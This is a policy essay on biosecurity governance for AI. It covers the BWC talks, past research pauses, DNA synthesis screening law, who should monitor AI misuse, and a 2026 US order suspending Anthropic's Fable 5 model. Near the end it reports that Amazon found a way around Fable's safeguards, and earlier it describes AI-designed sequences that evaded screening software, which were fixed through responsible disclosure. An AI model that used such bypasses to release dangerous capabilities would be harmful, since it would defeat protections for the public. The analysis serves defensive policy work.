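Talks in August 2026 made some progress. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, opened by pointing to AI-designed viruses as a reason to hurry. The United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding". An automatic United Nations transcript shows that on the last day delegates accepted a Dutch compromise, under which the verification talks would cover prohibited activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. By the end of the session, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the draft, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

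The remaining text includes some of the hardest disputes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out transfer controls. Some countries want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful purposes, and others insist on their right to refuse a sale. The bargain is much like the NPT's, which offers access in return for control, but biology has no inspectorate to make promises of peaceful use believable. Governments that restrict foreigners' access to biological AI models are likely to face the same demand for easier access.

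The working group has one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. Delegates may still withdraw their agreement to any paragraph if the whole report fails, and the Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini warned in August that the entire process "risks imploding" without a deal. If the report passes, a review conference in 2027 would have to approve it. The new group on verification would then report to the next conference, due in 2032. Meyer has suggested looking for parts of the package that the 2027 conference could put into effect at once. If developers had to wait for international verification of the ban on biological weapons, they would probably wait until well into the 2030s.

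## What rules on genetic engineering and gene synthesis show about the order of controls

Diplomats have not agreed on inspections for biological weapons, but scientists and national governments have made many other rules for biology. In the 1970s molecular biologists stopped certain experiments until they had agreed on precautions. In 2014 the American government stopped paying for some virus research until it had a way to review the work. Companies that make DNA to order, by contrast, were selling it around the world before any government asked them to check what they sold.

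### Asilomar and the pause on recombinant DNA

By 1973 scientists could join DNA from two different organisms and have bacteria copy the result, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some feared they might accidentally create a bacterium that spread outside the laboratory and made people ill. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would have put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Berg and his colleagues admitted that they were acting on a possible danger, since hardly anyone had measured the risk.

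Scientists seem to have kept to the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow it. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated danger. For riskier experiments, they wanted more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. They continued to rule out a few experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

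The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter. Institutions that did such work with NIH money had to set up biosafety committees, and a scientist who broke the rules could lose a grant. Researchers then tested some of the fears. NIH scientists working in a high-security laboratory found that bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval.

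An industry grew up despite the rules. Scientists working with the company Genentech made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved it as a medicine in 1982. Some researchers lost time, especially those who wanted to study tumour viruses, and James Watson later regretted signing the letter. But nobody could know that the fears were exaggerated until someone had done the tests. The NIH started with strict rules and could loosen them as evidence came in, which is close to what supporters of staged release now want for AI.

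### Why molecular biologists could stop

Only a small number of laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, and the people who ran them mostly knew one another. They were competing to publish first, but nobody would fall behind if everyone observed the pause. Nobody had a product on sale. Governments provided most of the money and could withdraw it. The pause also had a natural end, because the letter announcing it called for a meeting to review it.

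Few of these conditions hold for the developers of leading AI models, which are private companies with paying customers and investors. A company that pauses alone may lose both to a competitor. Research groups that publish biological design tools are more like the recombinant DNA laboratories of 1974. Many work at universities, compete for publications and depend on public grants, although there are far more of them.

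The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money. Many companies followed them anyway, partly to avoid legislation. Congress considered several bills in the late 1970s but passed none. Voluntary compliance was easier to get then because the companies were few and new, and most of their founders came from the same universities as the scientists who had asked for caution.

Critics complained that the scientists had settled a public question among themselves. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own temporary halt on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and allowed them only after a panel of residents had studied the matter.

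A more serious limit for AI is that the organisers of Asilomar were trying to prevent accidents and left biological weapons off the agenda. Scientists who might infect their own laboratories have good reason to follow safety rules, but someone who wants to cause an epidemic will look for a way round them. So although Asilomar is good evidence that researchers can agree to wait, it gives little reason to think that waiting would stop deliberate misuse.

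### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

Experiments on how bird flu might spread between mammals had alarmed many scientists since 2011, and in 2014 American government laboratories had several safety lapses with dangerous microbes. On 17 October 2014 the White House announced that it would not fund new studies likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading through the air between mammals. It asked researchers already funded by the government for such work to stop voluntarily.

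The pause ended 38 months later, on 19 December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services issued a framework for reviewing proposals. Under it, a committee of officials would weigh a project's risks and benefits before the department funded it.

Virologists objected that the pause covered too much. It initially stopped 21 projects, and the NIH later let ten continue, including work on MERS that scientists needed to study treatments. For some of those researchers, the government had in effect stopped the work before deciding whether it was dangerous.

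Others thought the framework was too weak. It covered only research that the department funded, and the committee reviewed only a few projects in its first years. The department did not publish the committee members' names or reasoning. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the department had not set a clear standard for which experiments researchers should refer to the committee.

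These complaints matter for proposals to hold back an AI capability "until monitoring is in place". The government ended the 2014 pause by issuing a review process, before anyone could know how well it would work. A similar pause for AI could end when a monitoring plan is published. If legislators want the monitoring to work, they have to write tests into the condition, such as minimum figures for a detection network's coverage and speed.

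The United States has since suspended research again before writing the rules for it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered new rules for dangerous research, and in June the NIH began suspending projects that might be covered. The new policy came out on 28 July 2026. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the policy forbids federal support for research that could seriously harm society and seeks or risks one of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe spread more easily. A new board outside the funding agencies will review doubtful cases. Agencies had 120 days to publish detailed guidance, and projects that the NIH had flagged would stay suspended until the guidance was finished. A researcher whose project the NIH stopped in June 2025 could therefore wait 17 months to learn which rules applied.

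*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans the most dangerous work rather than pausing it. It states that some research should not go ahead "in any circumstance" because its possible benefits do not outweigh its risks.

The same policy treats AI quite differently. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials did not cut off funding for biological research that uses AI. They will convene a group from several agencies to follow developments, including research done entirely on computers, so monitoring will happen alongside access. This is defensible if most of the danger is in the laboratory, but researchers can publish a tool before any official has seen it.

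### How suppliers check an order

Commercial DNA synthesis developed in the opposite order. By the early 2000s scientists could order genes over the internet. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) notes that researchers first published ways to rebuild viruses from DNA more than two decades ago, and that biologists have recognised since then that a malicious person could use DNA synthesis to do outsized harm. According to CSIS, two Canadian scientists recreated the extinct horsepox virus in 2017 for about $100,000, using DNA from a commercial supplier. They wanted to improve vaccines and cancer treatments, but horsepox is a close relative of smallpox and the work caused widespread alarm.

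When a supplier's screening software matches an order to a known pathogen or toxin, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before they decide whether to make the DNA. A match alone does not justify refusing the order, because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

In 2009 several suppliers of synthetic DNA founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening procedure. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a company that makes synthetic DNA, considers the procedure useful but calls it largely an "honor system" because nobody enforces it. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a supplier that skips it can offer a faster and cheaper service. Because this puts careful companies at a disadvantage,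 he and others in the industry have asked Congress to regulate them.

Voluntary screening also leaves people outside the industry unsure how much of the market it covers. Senator Ossoff's office (2026) published a letter to the White House science office warning that some suppliers may not check customers thoroughly or keep records of past orders. Without records, investigators who find a suspicious pathogen cannot trace who bought the DNA.

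### From guidance to a condition of funding

The American government moved slowly. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) reports that officials published voluntary guidance for suppliers in 2010 and that the industry updated its own standards in 2017. In 2023 the government revised its guidance, and an order from President Biden led to a new approach that would use federal research money to make screening compulsory.

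The White House science office released the resulting framework on 29 April 2024. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the federal health department's preparedness office, describes the central rule, under which scientists with federal life-science grants would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from suppliers that followed the framework. The requirement was due to start in spring 2025.

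On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace the 2024 framework within 90 days. Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* reports that the new version had to include ways to verify screening and enforce the rules. Both requirements were sensible because the 2024 framework relied heavily on suppliers' own declarations. But the deadline passed in August 2025 without a replacement, so for more than a year suppliers had a framework the government had promised to change.

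The delay affected suppliers. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, pointed out that on 13 October 2026 they were due to start looking for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they do not resemble anything on a government list. As of early October, officials had not issued the guidance they had promised on how to do this.

The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the rules. Scientists with federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must check its customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It must also report flagged orders and keep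 its records for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers and software by posing as an attacker. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from federal money for up to five years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which scientists use to make DNA in their own laboratories. Manufacturers must build new machines to run a job only after a verified screening service has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline work. This is harder to arrange than a check at a factory, but without it customers could avoid the suppliers' checks by buying a single machine.

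### The rules at the end of 2026

Congress has not yet made screening compulsory for everyone. Senators Cotton and Klobuchar's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would do so. California has already passed a law, which CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026) summarises. The table compares the bill and the California law with the November policy.

| | Federal policy of November 2026 | Senate bill | California law |
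|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force in stages until October 2027 | Introduced in January 2026, not passed | Passed in September 2026 |
| Who is covered | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want their business | Anyone who sells synthetic DNA, RNA or the machines to people in the United States | Anyone who makes or sells them in California |
| Standard | Rules, list and software tests from NIST | Regulations from the Commerce Department, updated at least every two years | The 2024 federal framework |
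| Proof of compliance | Certification and tests by NIST | Audits and unannounced tests | A public statement by the supplier |
| Maximum penalty | Five years without federal funding | $750,000 for a company | $5,000 a day |

The California law shows how quickly a fixed technical standard can become outdated. It requires suppliers to follow the September 2024 version of the framework, which the federal government replaced five weeks after the law passed. The Senate bill avoids this problem by requiring the Commerce Department to keep its regulations up to date and create a fast way to add newly discovered dangers to the list.

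The bill also tries to keep screening from burdening ordinary science. Universities with a good record could get faster reviews. Suppliers could skip customer checks for clearly harmless products, and the government would help them judge doubtful orders. Suppliers would also share limited information about worrying orders so that someone could notice patterns across companies. The bill describes screening as a "stopgap" while the government works out a broader strategy.

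Biosecurity specialists broadly welcomed the November policy. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, the bioengineer Drew Endy regards the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress. Kevin Esvelt thinks the policy will make DNA harder to misuse but objects that some of its terms are vague and that it covers only federally funded researchers. He hopes suppliers will respond by screening all their customers.

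That hope is reasonable for a supplier with many federally funded customers, since running two systems would be a nuisance, but a supplier that sells only to private companies gains nothing from certification. NTI therefore wants Congress to combine the Senate bill with a similar one in the House and pass the result early in 2027. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed by early January lapses, and its supporters have to introduce it again.

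Another weakness is that the policy gives NIST most of the work but no guaranteed funding, and Endy doubts that the money will arrive in time. CSIS had already warned that the administration's proposed cuts threatened NIST's work on biosecurity. If NIST tests software slowly, the October 2027 date could slip as earlier deadlines did.

Support for a law is unusually wide. The open letter of June 2026 had 69 signatories, according to NSCEB (2026), the national commission on biotechnology. Quartz (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among them, along with scientists, national security officials and executives of DNA companies. The letter acknowledges that evidence about the present danger from AI is mixed, but says the case for screening does not depend on a particular view of AI. It also asks suppliers to keep records of orders, so that investigators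 can trace a threat that got past screening.

The AI companies asked for rules that would mostly apply to others. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* lists as an advantage of screening that it places little burden on AI developers. The signatories did not offer to delay any model until Congress acted. Their support is still useful, because lawmakers rarely hear the same request from AI companies, their critics and the industry that would have to comply.

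### Screening outside the United States

Other governments are working on similar measures. Britain published voluntary guidance for suppliers and buyers in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory checks as part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states would have to approve. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, says New Zealand is also working on such measures. She expects American rules to spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet them.

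The Senate bill would use this pressure directly, since it applies to anyone who sells to people in the United States. But it would not affect a foreign supplier with no American customers. ChinaTalk reports that about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, and proposes that the American and Chinese governments discuss screening in their talks on AI.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), writing for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, describe what success might look like in 2030. They want more than 80% of suppliers to check both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while DNA remains cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers. If the 80% target applies worldwide, it can't be met without China, because coverage would reach only 66% even if every supplier elsewhere screened.

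Monrad and colleagues also want to prevent people from learning which suppliers are lax. If 80% of suppliers screen orders and each of those catches 90% of dangerous ones, a malicious buyer who chooses a supplier at random has a 72% chance of being caught. That chance falls to zero if the buyer knows which suppliers do not screen. A high average detection rate across the industry can therefore offer little protection against a well-informed attacker. Confidentiality helps for a time, but a law that covers every supplier would solve the problem more reliably.

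### Repairing the software before publication

In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that sequences designed with AI had exposed a weakness in suppliers' screening software. Most of the affected software had been repaired by then.

The researchers, led by a team at Microsoft, had started the project two years earlier. They followed the computer security practice of private disclosure and first informed the makers of screening software, DNA suppliers and government officials. The software makers then wrote improvements and tested them with the researchers, and suppliers could install the new versions before the public knew about the problem. The new versions performed much better but did not catch everything.

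The published article leaves out the most sensitive data and methods. A non-profit organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, keeps them and checks who is asking and why before it shares them. This staged access, applied to a research finding instead of an AI model, still lets other scientists examine the work once approved.

This is one of the best examples of a patch in biology that advocates of early access to AI models could cite. The method worked because a few organisations make most of the programs and could all be told in confidence. It would have been much harder if every supplier had written its own program.

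But the design tools were already public when the researchers began, so suppliers were exposed until the repair was finished. Two years is several times the four to seven months by which open-weight models have recently trailed the leading ones.

A developer could shorten that exposure by giving the makers of screening software access to a new biological design tool before publishing it. The makers would test their programs against the tool's designs and fix what they could. This form of monitoring first might delay a release by weeks or months instead of years, and even a university group could manage it. OpenAI's work with Fourth Eon is a voluntary step in this direction.

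Some weaknesses are hard to repair, however. Teran (2026) reports in *AIxBio Horizon Scan* that analysts think the Senate bill relies too heavily on comparing orders with known sequences. They recommend software that predicts what a sequence does. The bill directs NIST to study such methods, and the November policy puts NIST in charge of the list of dangerous sequences and the method for updating it. But predicting function is still a research problem, so nobody can promise a solution by a given date. If AI models could not be released until software could recognise any dangerous design, their release might be delayed indefinitely.

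### What the precedents mean for releasing AI models

The US government has mostly controlled biology through conditions on research grants. It did so in 1976, in 2014 and in the screening policy of 2026, and each time the rules did not cover privately funded work. The companies that build the leading AI models do not depend on research grants, so such conditions would not bind them. A closer equivalent for these companies is government purchasing, and SecureBio proposes requiring tests of any model the government buys. Grants could still influence university groups that build biological design tools. A funding agency could require these groups to test a tool with the makers of screening software before publishing it, much as the NIH required biosafety committees in 1976.

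The history of DNA synthesis gives some support to releasing first and monitoring later. Suppliers developed working checks while their industry grew. When the Senate bill appeared, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) noted that many leading American firms already met the standards the bill would impose. Suppliers also learned from real orders which customers and sequences cause difficulty, and no regulator could have known this in advance. A rule written in 2000 might have been clumsy and slowed vaccine research.

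On the other hand, the federal policy will not be fully enforced until October 2027, 18 years after the industry's first common procedure, and even then it will not cover private customers. Since 2009, nobody is publicly known to have used mail-order DNA to start an epidemic. That may be because the checks worked, because few people wanted to, or because those who did lacked the laboratory skill. If lack of skill was the main obstacle, the record is a poor guide to a future in which AI supplies more of that skill, and the same gap in screening could become much more dangerous.

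Some consequences of late control are also permanent. The biosecurity scholar Gigi Gronvall points out that the November policy applies only to new benchtop synthesisers. Many older machines are already in laboratories, and the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer replacements. Manufacturers have some influence over the owners of old machines because the machines wear out and need supplies, which is not true of a published AI model.

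Gronvall also points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from a supplier. Screening therefore closes only one route, a limitation of every plan that puts it first. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whatever the source of an outbreak.

Making compulsory screening a condition for releasing AI models would delay them for a fairly long time. If Congress passed the Senate bill in March 2027, the Commerce Department would have until March 2028 to write the regulations, and suppliers would then need time to comply. A new model held back from the end of 2026 would therefore wait at least 15 months, more than twice the upper estimate of the recent lag between closed and open models. A government could avoid most of this wait by passing the screening law before the next dangerous capability appears, and the law would be useful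 even if no one delayed a model.

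## Who should operate the monitoring

The November policy divides control of DNA orders among suppliers, NIST and the agencies that award grants. The United States has no comparable arrangement for leading AI models. The companies that develop them normally monitor use, evaluate that monitoring and decide on release themselves.

Operating the monitoring, certifying that it works and deciding on release are separate powers with different requirements. An operator needs access to the data and staff who can act on it at any hour. A certifier should have nothing to lose by finding a fault. Whoever decides on release has to weigh a danger to everyone against benefits to patients, scientists and shareholders, and needs a legal mandate as well as technical advice to do so.

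### What each candidate can see

| Candidate | What it sees | Expertise | Legal power | Conflict of interest | Accountability and trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Every request to the models they host | AI models, and increasingly biology | Can close accounts | They earn money from the users they check | Answer mainly to owners and customers |
| DNA suppliers | Orders and customers | Genetic sequences | Can refuse a sale | Each refusal costs revenue | Scientists know them, the public hardly does |
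| Public-health agencies | Test results, sewage, clusters of illness | Disease | Can demand reports and take emergency measures | May fear blame for a missed outbreak or a false alarm | Answer to elected governments and need public goodwill |
| Security agencies | Intelligence on people, groups and states | Adversaries | Can investigate, often in secret | May gain from collecting more than the task needs | Secrecy makes trust hard to earn |
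| AI safety institutes | Models that companies let them test | Testing AI models | Usually cannot block a release | Depend on companies for access | Answer to ministers |
| Independent non-profits | What companies and health departments share | Often deep in one speciality | None | Depend on donors and on access | Answer to their boards and funders |
| An international body | What governments report | Mostly borrowed from members | Whatever a treaty grants | Members' rivalries | Widely legitimate but slow |

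The company that hosts a model should monitor its use, because only the host can stop an answer before the user sees it. A government agency could do this only by reading the questions of millions of people, including patients who ask about their symptoms. The company's conflict of interest is serious, but an outsider can test its monitoring without taking it over. Open-weight models have no operator who could be assigned to monitor them. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra describes the open models her team tested as quite comparable in ability to the leading ones.

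DNA suppliers should operate synthesis screening for much the same reason, since they hold the order and can decline to ship it. A public office that checked every order would build up a record of each drug company's research, which a thief or a competitor would value highly. It is safer for suppliers to keep that information and report an order only if it remains suspicious after they have contacted the customer.

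Public-health agencies are best placed to run biosurveillance. SecureBio and its university partners can find an unfamiliar virus in sewage, but they can't order a hospital to test patients or trace anyone's contacts. Contractors can do the sequencing as long as a health agency is responsible for acting on the result. Britain is moving in this direction. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026) describes a Biothreats Radar that gives officials real-time data on biological incidents, and new metagenomic monitoring in health and security settings. Responsibility is more scattered in the United States. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that the 2022 national biodefence strategy involves fifteen federal agencies with overlapping authority, and that none of them coordinates the work.

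Security agencies could reasonably do part of the work because an attacker would probably act in secret. Participants at a workshop summarised by CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, saw renewed interest at the Pentagon in deterring biological attacks, with a focus on timely detection and attribution. Attribution needs intelligence that a health department doesn't have. But if people believe that the police analyse their sewage or medical samples, some will refuse to take part. Metagenomic sequencing also picks up human DNA, which the laboratory should remove from the data before sharing it. A sensible division would leave sampling with health agencies and give investigators only the pathogen's sequence, unless a court allows more.

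An international body would struggle to run the monitoring day to day, because it would depend on governments for data and biology has no equivalent of the IAEA's inspectors. It could still set common standards and pass warnings between countries. RAND found that several of its nine measures lose their effect if the United States acts alone, since someone refused by companies in one country can turn to companies in another.

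Non-profits are less independent than their name suggests. RAND's *AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists the donors who funded its strategy, including a trust that gave on the recommendation of Coefficient Giving, a large funder of work on AI and pandemic risks. RAND says donors have no influence on its findings. Donors who already worry about AI have no product to protect, but a research group that depends on them may find that alarming results attract more money than reassuring ones. Neither these ties nor SecureBio's ties to OpenAI disqualify an evaluator, but they are good reasons to have more than one evaluator and to publish the methods.

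### Three weak signals

RAND argues for pooling signals because an attacker might try different AI models, approach several DNA suppliers and buy materials from separate vendors, a scenario reprinted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*. In RAND's view, only someone who can analyse all these signals together will recognise the pattern.

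An AI company might notice an account whose questions don't quite fit the work its owner described. A DNA supplier might receive a permitted order from a customer whose institution it can't fully confirm, and an equipment vendor might sell an ordinary machine to a new firm with no record of research. Each of these often happens for innocent reasons, and none alone would justify calling the police. But if all three signals concern the same person within a few months, somebody should at least ask that person what the work is for.

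Some invented numbers show how much pooling could help. Suppose a million people a year deal with all three kinds of company, and ten of them plan serious harm. Each company's checks flag half of the planners and 2% of everyone else. The third column of the table assumes that being flagged by one company doesn't make someone more likely to be flagged by another. In the last column, 500 of the innocent people are virologists whose work looks suspicious to everybody, so each company has a 50% chance of flagging each of them.

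| Rule for referring someone | Planners referred, out of 10 | Innocent people referred | Innocent people referred, with virologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flag from the AI company | 5 | 20,000 | 20,240 |
| Flags from any two companies | 5 | 1,180 | 1,430 |
| Flags from all three | About 1 | 8 | 70 |

Requiring any two flags finds as many planners as the AI company would find alone, while referring only about a seventeenth as many innocent people. Still, fewer than one in 200 of these referrals concerns a planner, so a referral should lead to a polite inquiry rather than an arrest. The strictest rule produces a very short list but misses almost nine planners in ten. Nearly nine in ten of the innocent people on that list are virologists, because the same research raises every flag. Reviewers could clear most of them quickly by checking their publications and employer.

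RAND's claim is therefore sound in principle, but its value depends on how strongly innocent signals are correlated and on whether planners leave signals at all. Someone who uses an open-weight model leaves no signals with an AI company, and a state programme that buys through respectable institutions may leave none with anyone. Companies could estimate the correlation now by comparing past flags, under legal protection, and counting how often they flagged the same legitimate customers.

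The companies also have to know when they are looking at the same person. They could use a shared secret key to turn each customer's verified identity into a code, and send only the codes to a clearing house. The clearing house would learn which codes match without learning any names, and could ask the companies for more information when two did. This works only if every company checks identities, since a person could otherwise give each one a different name.

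When people download biological design tools, there is no host to flag suspicious use. Guerra told Axios that drug companies already restrict access to many of their tools and data, and that open ones, including those from universities, concern her more. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that such tools keep a record of how a sequence was produced. The computer's hardware would sign the record, and each entry would include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so a later change would be obvious. A DNA supplier could then ask for the record with an order. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) includes a check of this kind among seven priorities chosen for feasibility and likely effect.

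Someone with bad intentions could use a tool that keeps no record, so a missing record would be informative only after most honest customers had begun to supply one. Until then, it would mainly identify small or poor laboratories. Berke and colleagues regard the technology as mature and see greater obstacles in the lack of an operator for the shared system, the uneven burden on researchers, and the shortage of people able to review the records and act on them. They want policymakers to decide who will govern the system before anyone invests further in the engineering.

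### What sharing requires

A company that reports a customer on weak evidence may breach a contract or a privacy law, and the customer may sue. Rivals that exchange information about customers may also breach competition law. American law protects banks from lawsuits when they report suspicious transactions to a unit of the Treasury. A similar statute for biology could protect companies that report in good faith, but only if they send the information to a named body for a stated purpose. Without that condition, the statute would let companies share customers' secrets freely.

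Privacy limits should apply at each step. The clearing house doesn't need a researcher's conversations with an AI model to learn that two companies have raised a flag, and it could delete unmatched flags after, say, a year. Participants in a 2025 RAND and NTI workshop in Paris asked for information sharing that preserves privacy (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures*, 2025). Guerra cites human genome data as a precedent, because researchers can already get managed access to it under rules that protect the people it came from. The comparison holds for storing data safely, but it is weaker for reporting suspicions, since the people in a genome database are not under suspicion.

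Each step should also have a threshold. Two weak flags might justify a review by a biologist, and a question left unanswered by that review might justify a referral to the police. A single grave flag, such as a clear statement of intent to kill, should be enough. The clearing house could publish how many people it reviewed, referred and cleared each year without revealing what sets off a flag. If it refers thousands of people and investigators find nothing, legislators would have grounds to raise the threshold for referral.

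Pooling also makes mistakes more harmful. A scientist whom one AI company wrongly suspects can use another, but a shared warning could shut them out of every model and every DNA supplier. In the invented example, if reviewers cleared 95% of the 1,430 innocent people, about 70 would still be under suspicion. Each of them should learn of the flag as soon as telling them would not spoil an investigation, and should be able to appeal to someone who had no part in raising it. If the appeal succeeds, every company that received the warning should have to delete it within days. Banking is a poor model here because banks are not allowed to tell customers they have reported them, and people can lose an account without ever learning why. This problem already arises in one of Anthropic's five cases, in which it warned other AI companies.

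Some legal duties to report already exist. Doctors and laboratories must report listed diseases to health departments. The November policy requires certified DNA suppliers to report flagged orders as the rules take effect. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, and the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The reporting duties in both AI laws cover incidents, so a company can comply without reporting a customer whose questions merely look worrying. These reports also go to different offices. A law requiring each office to look for matches with the others' reports would be closer to RAND's proposal than another separate reporting duty.

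### Certifying that the monitoring works

Independent evaluators mostly test what a model can do and what it refuses. These tests don't show whether monitoring works, because a model that refuses every dangerous question could still run on a service where nobody reads the alerts. To certify the monitoring, a certifier also has to find out whether staff notice a suspicious account, how quickly they act, and how many legitimate researchers they block. That requires access to the company's procedures and permission to pose as a customer.

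One way to organise the monitoring is through a voluntary seal of approval, which Virginia is studying. According to SecureBio, a 2026 law directed the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to examine whether an "Independent Verification Organization" framework is feasible. So far, companies have no obligations under the framework.

A certification seal works well when the buyer bears the risk, as with an electric heater. Most victims of an epidemic would never have used the model, and a customer who wants fewer refusals may even prefer a product without the seal. Companies would therefore need another incentive to join a voluntary scheme for biology. SecureBio's proposed protection from liability would attract them, though a broad exemption could leave victims without compensation if the verifier was careless.

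If a company chooses and pays its own verifier, a strict verifier loses business to a lenient one. To avoid this, a government could license the verifiers, collect a fee from every developer and assign the work itself. It could also test the verifiers by giving two of them the same model without telling either about the other. Its AI safety institutes could run these checks on the verifiers, or certify the most dangerous capabilities themselves, since some of the tests involve information that private firms should not hold.

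### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, which combines public money with help from AI companies. According to the government's description, republished by the St Kitts Nevis Observer, the lab will receive £100 million from the government. OpenAI will contribute £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will contribute up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and the British company Basecamp Research will collaborate on research and offer some of their tools.

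The companies' share is up to two thirds of the announced £300 million, but it comes as their own products and services. Credits can't pay a nurse or buy a sequencing machine, and they cost a company less than their face value if it has spare computing power. The lab will have to fund its physical work from the government's £100 million and whatever philanthropists add. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports a further £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures, and £120 million more for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.

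At first the lab will build tools to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. It will work with the British agencies for human health, animal health and defence science, and help the medicines regulator prepare for AI-designed drugs. The government has not asked it to read people's conversations with AI models, certify companies' safeguards or approve releases. The companies' contributions are therefore much less troubling than they would be for a regulator, since a lab can use Claude or GPT-Rosalind to search sequencing data without judging whether either model is safe.

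The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, whose members the government has yet to announce. It could still become less independent if its methods come to depend on two suppliers that can change their prices or withdraw access. It could reduce that risk by building tools that also run on other models and by publishing what the credits pay for. People also move between government and the AI companies. Matt Clifford, quoted praising the lab in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Reid, 2026), used to advise the Prime Minister on AI and now leads Anthropic's international affairs. His move is a good reason to keep the lab out of decisions about Anthropic's models, though it is not evidence of improper influence. Britain's separate AI Security Institute is better placed to advise on those decisions.

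### How the US government stopped Fable 5

The clearest example of a government deciding on a release is the American order against Fable 5. According to *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic received a letter on 12 June 2026, three days after it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone.

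Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source close to Anthropic who said that officials, in an initial phone call, gave the company 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. SecureBio's account says that Commerce reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, which is incorrect because that demand came in the formal letter. Administration sources told Fox Business that Anthropic had brushed off the government's concerns, while the source close to the company said that officials had given no details and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

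The concern was mainly about cyberattacks. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had told the government of a way around Fable's safeguards. Officials believed it opened up the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's stronger model. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports a further reason, given in the letter, which was Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's fear that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. None of these accounts gives biology as a reason, so the episode is useful evidence about how governments make such decisions but not about how they would judge a biological danger.

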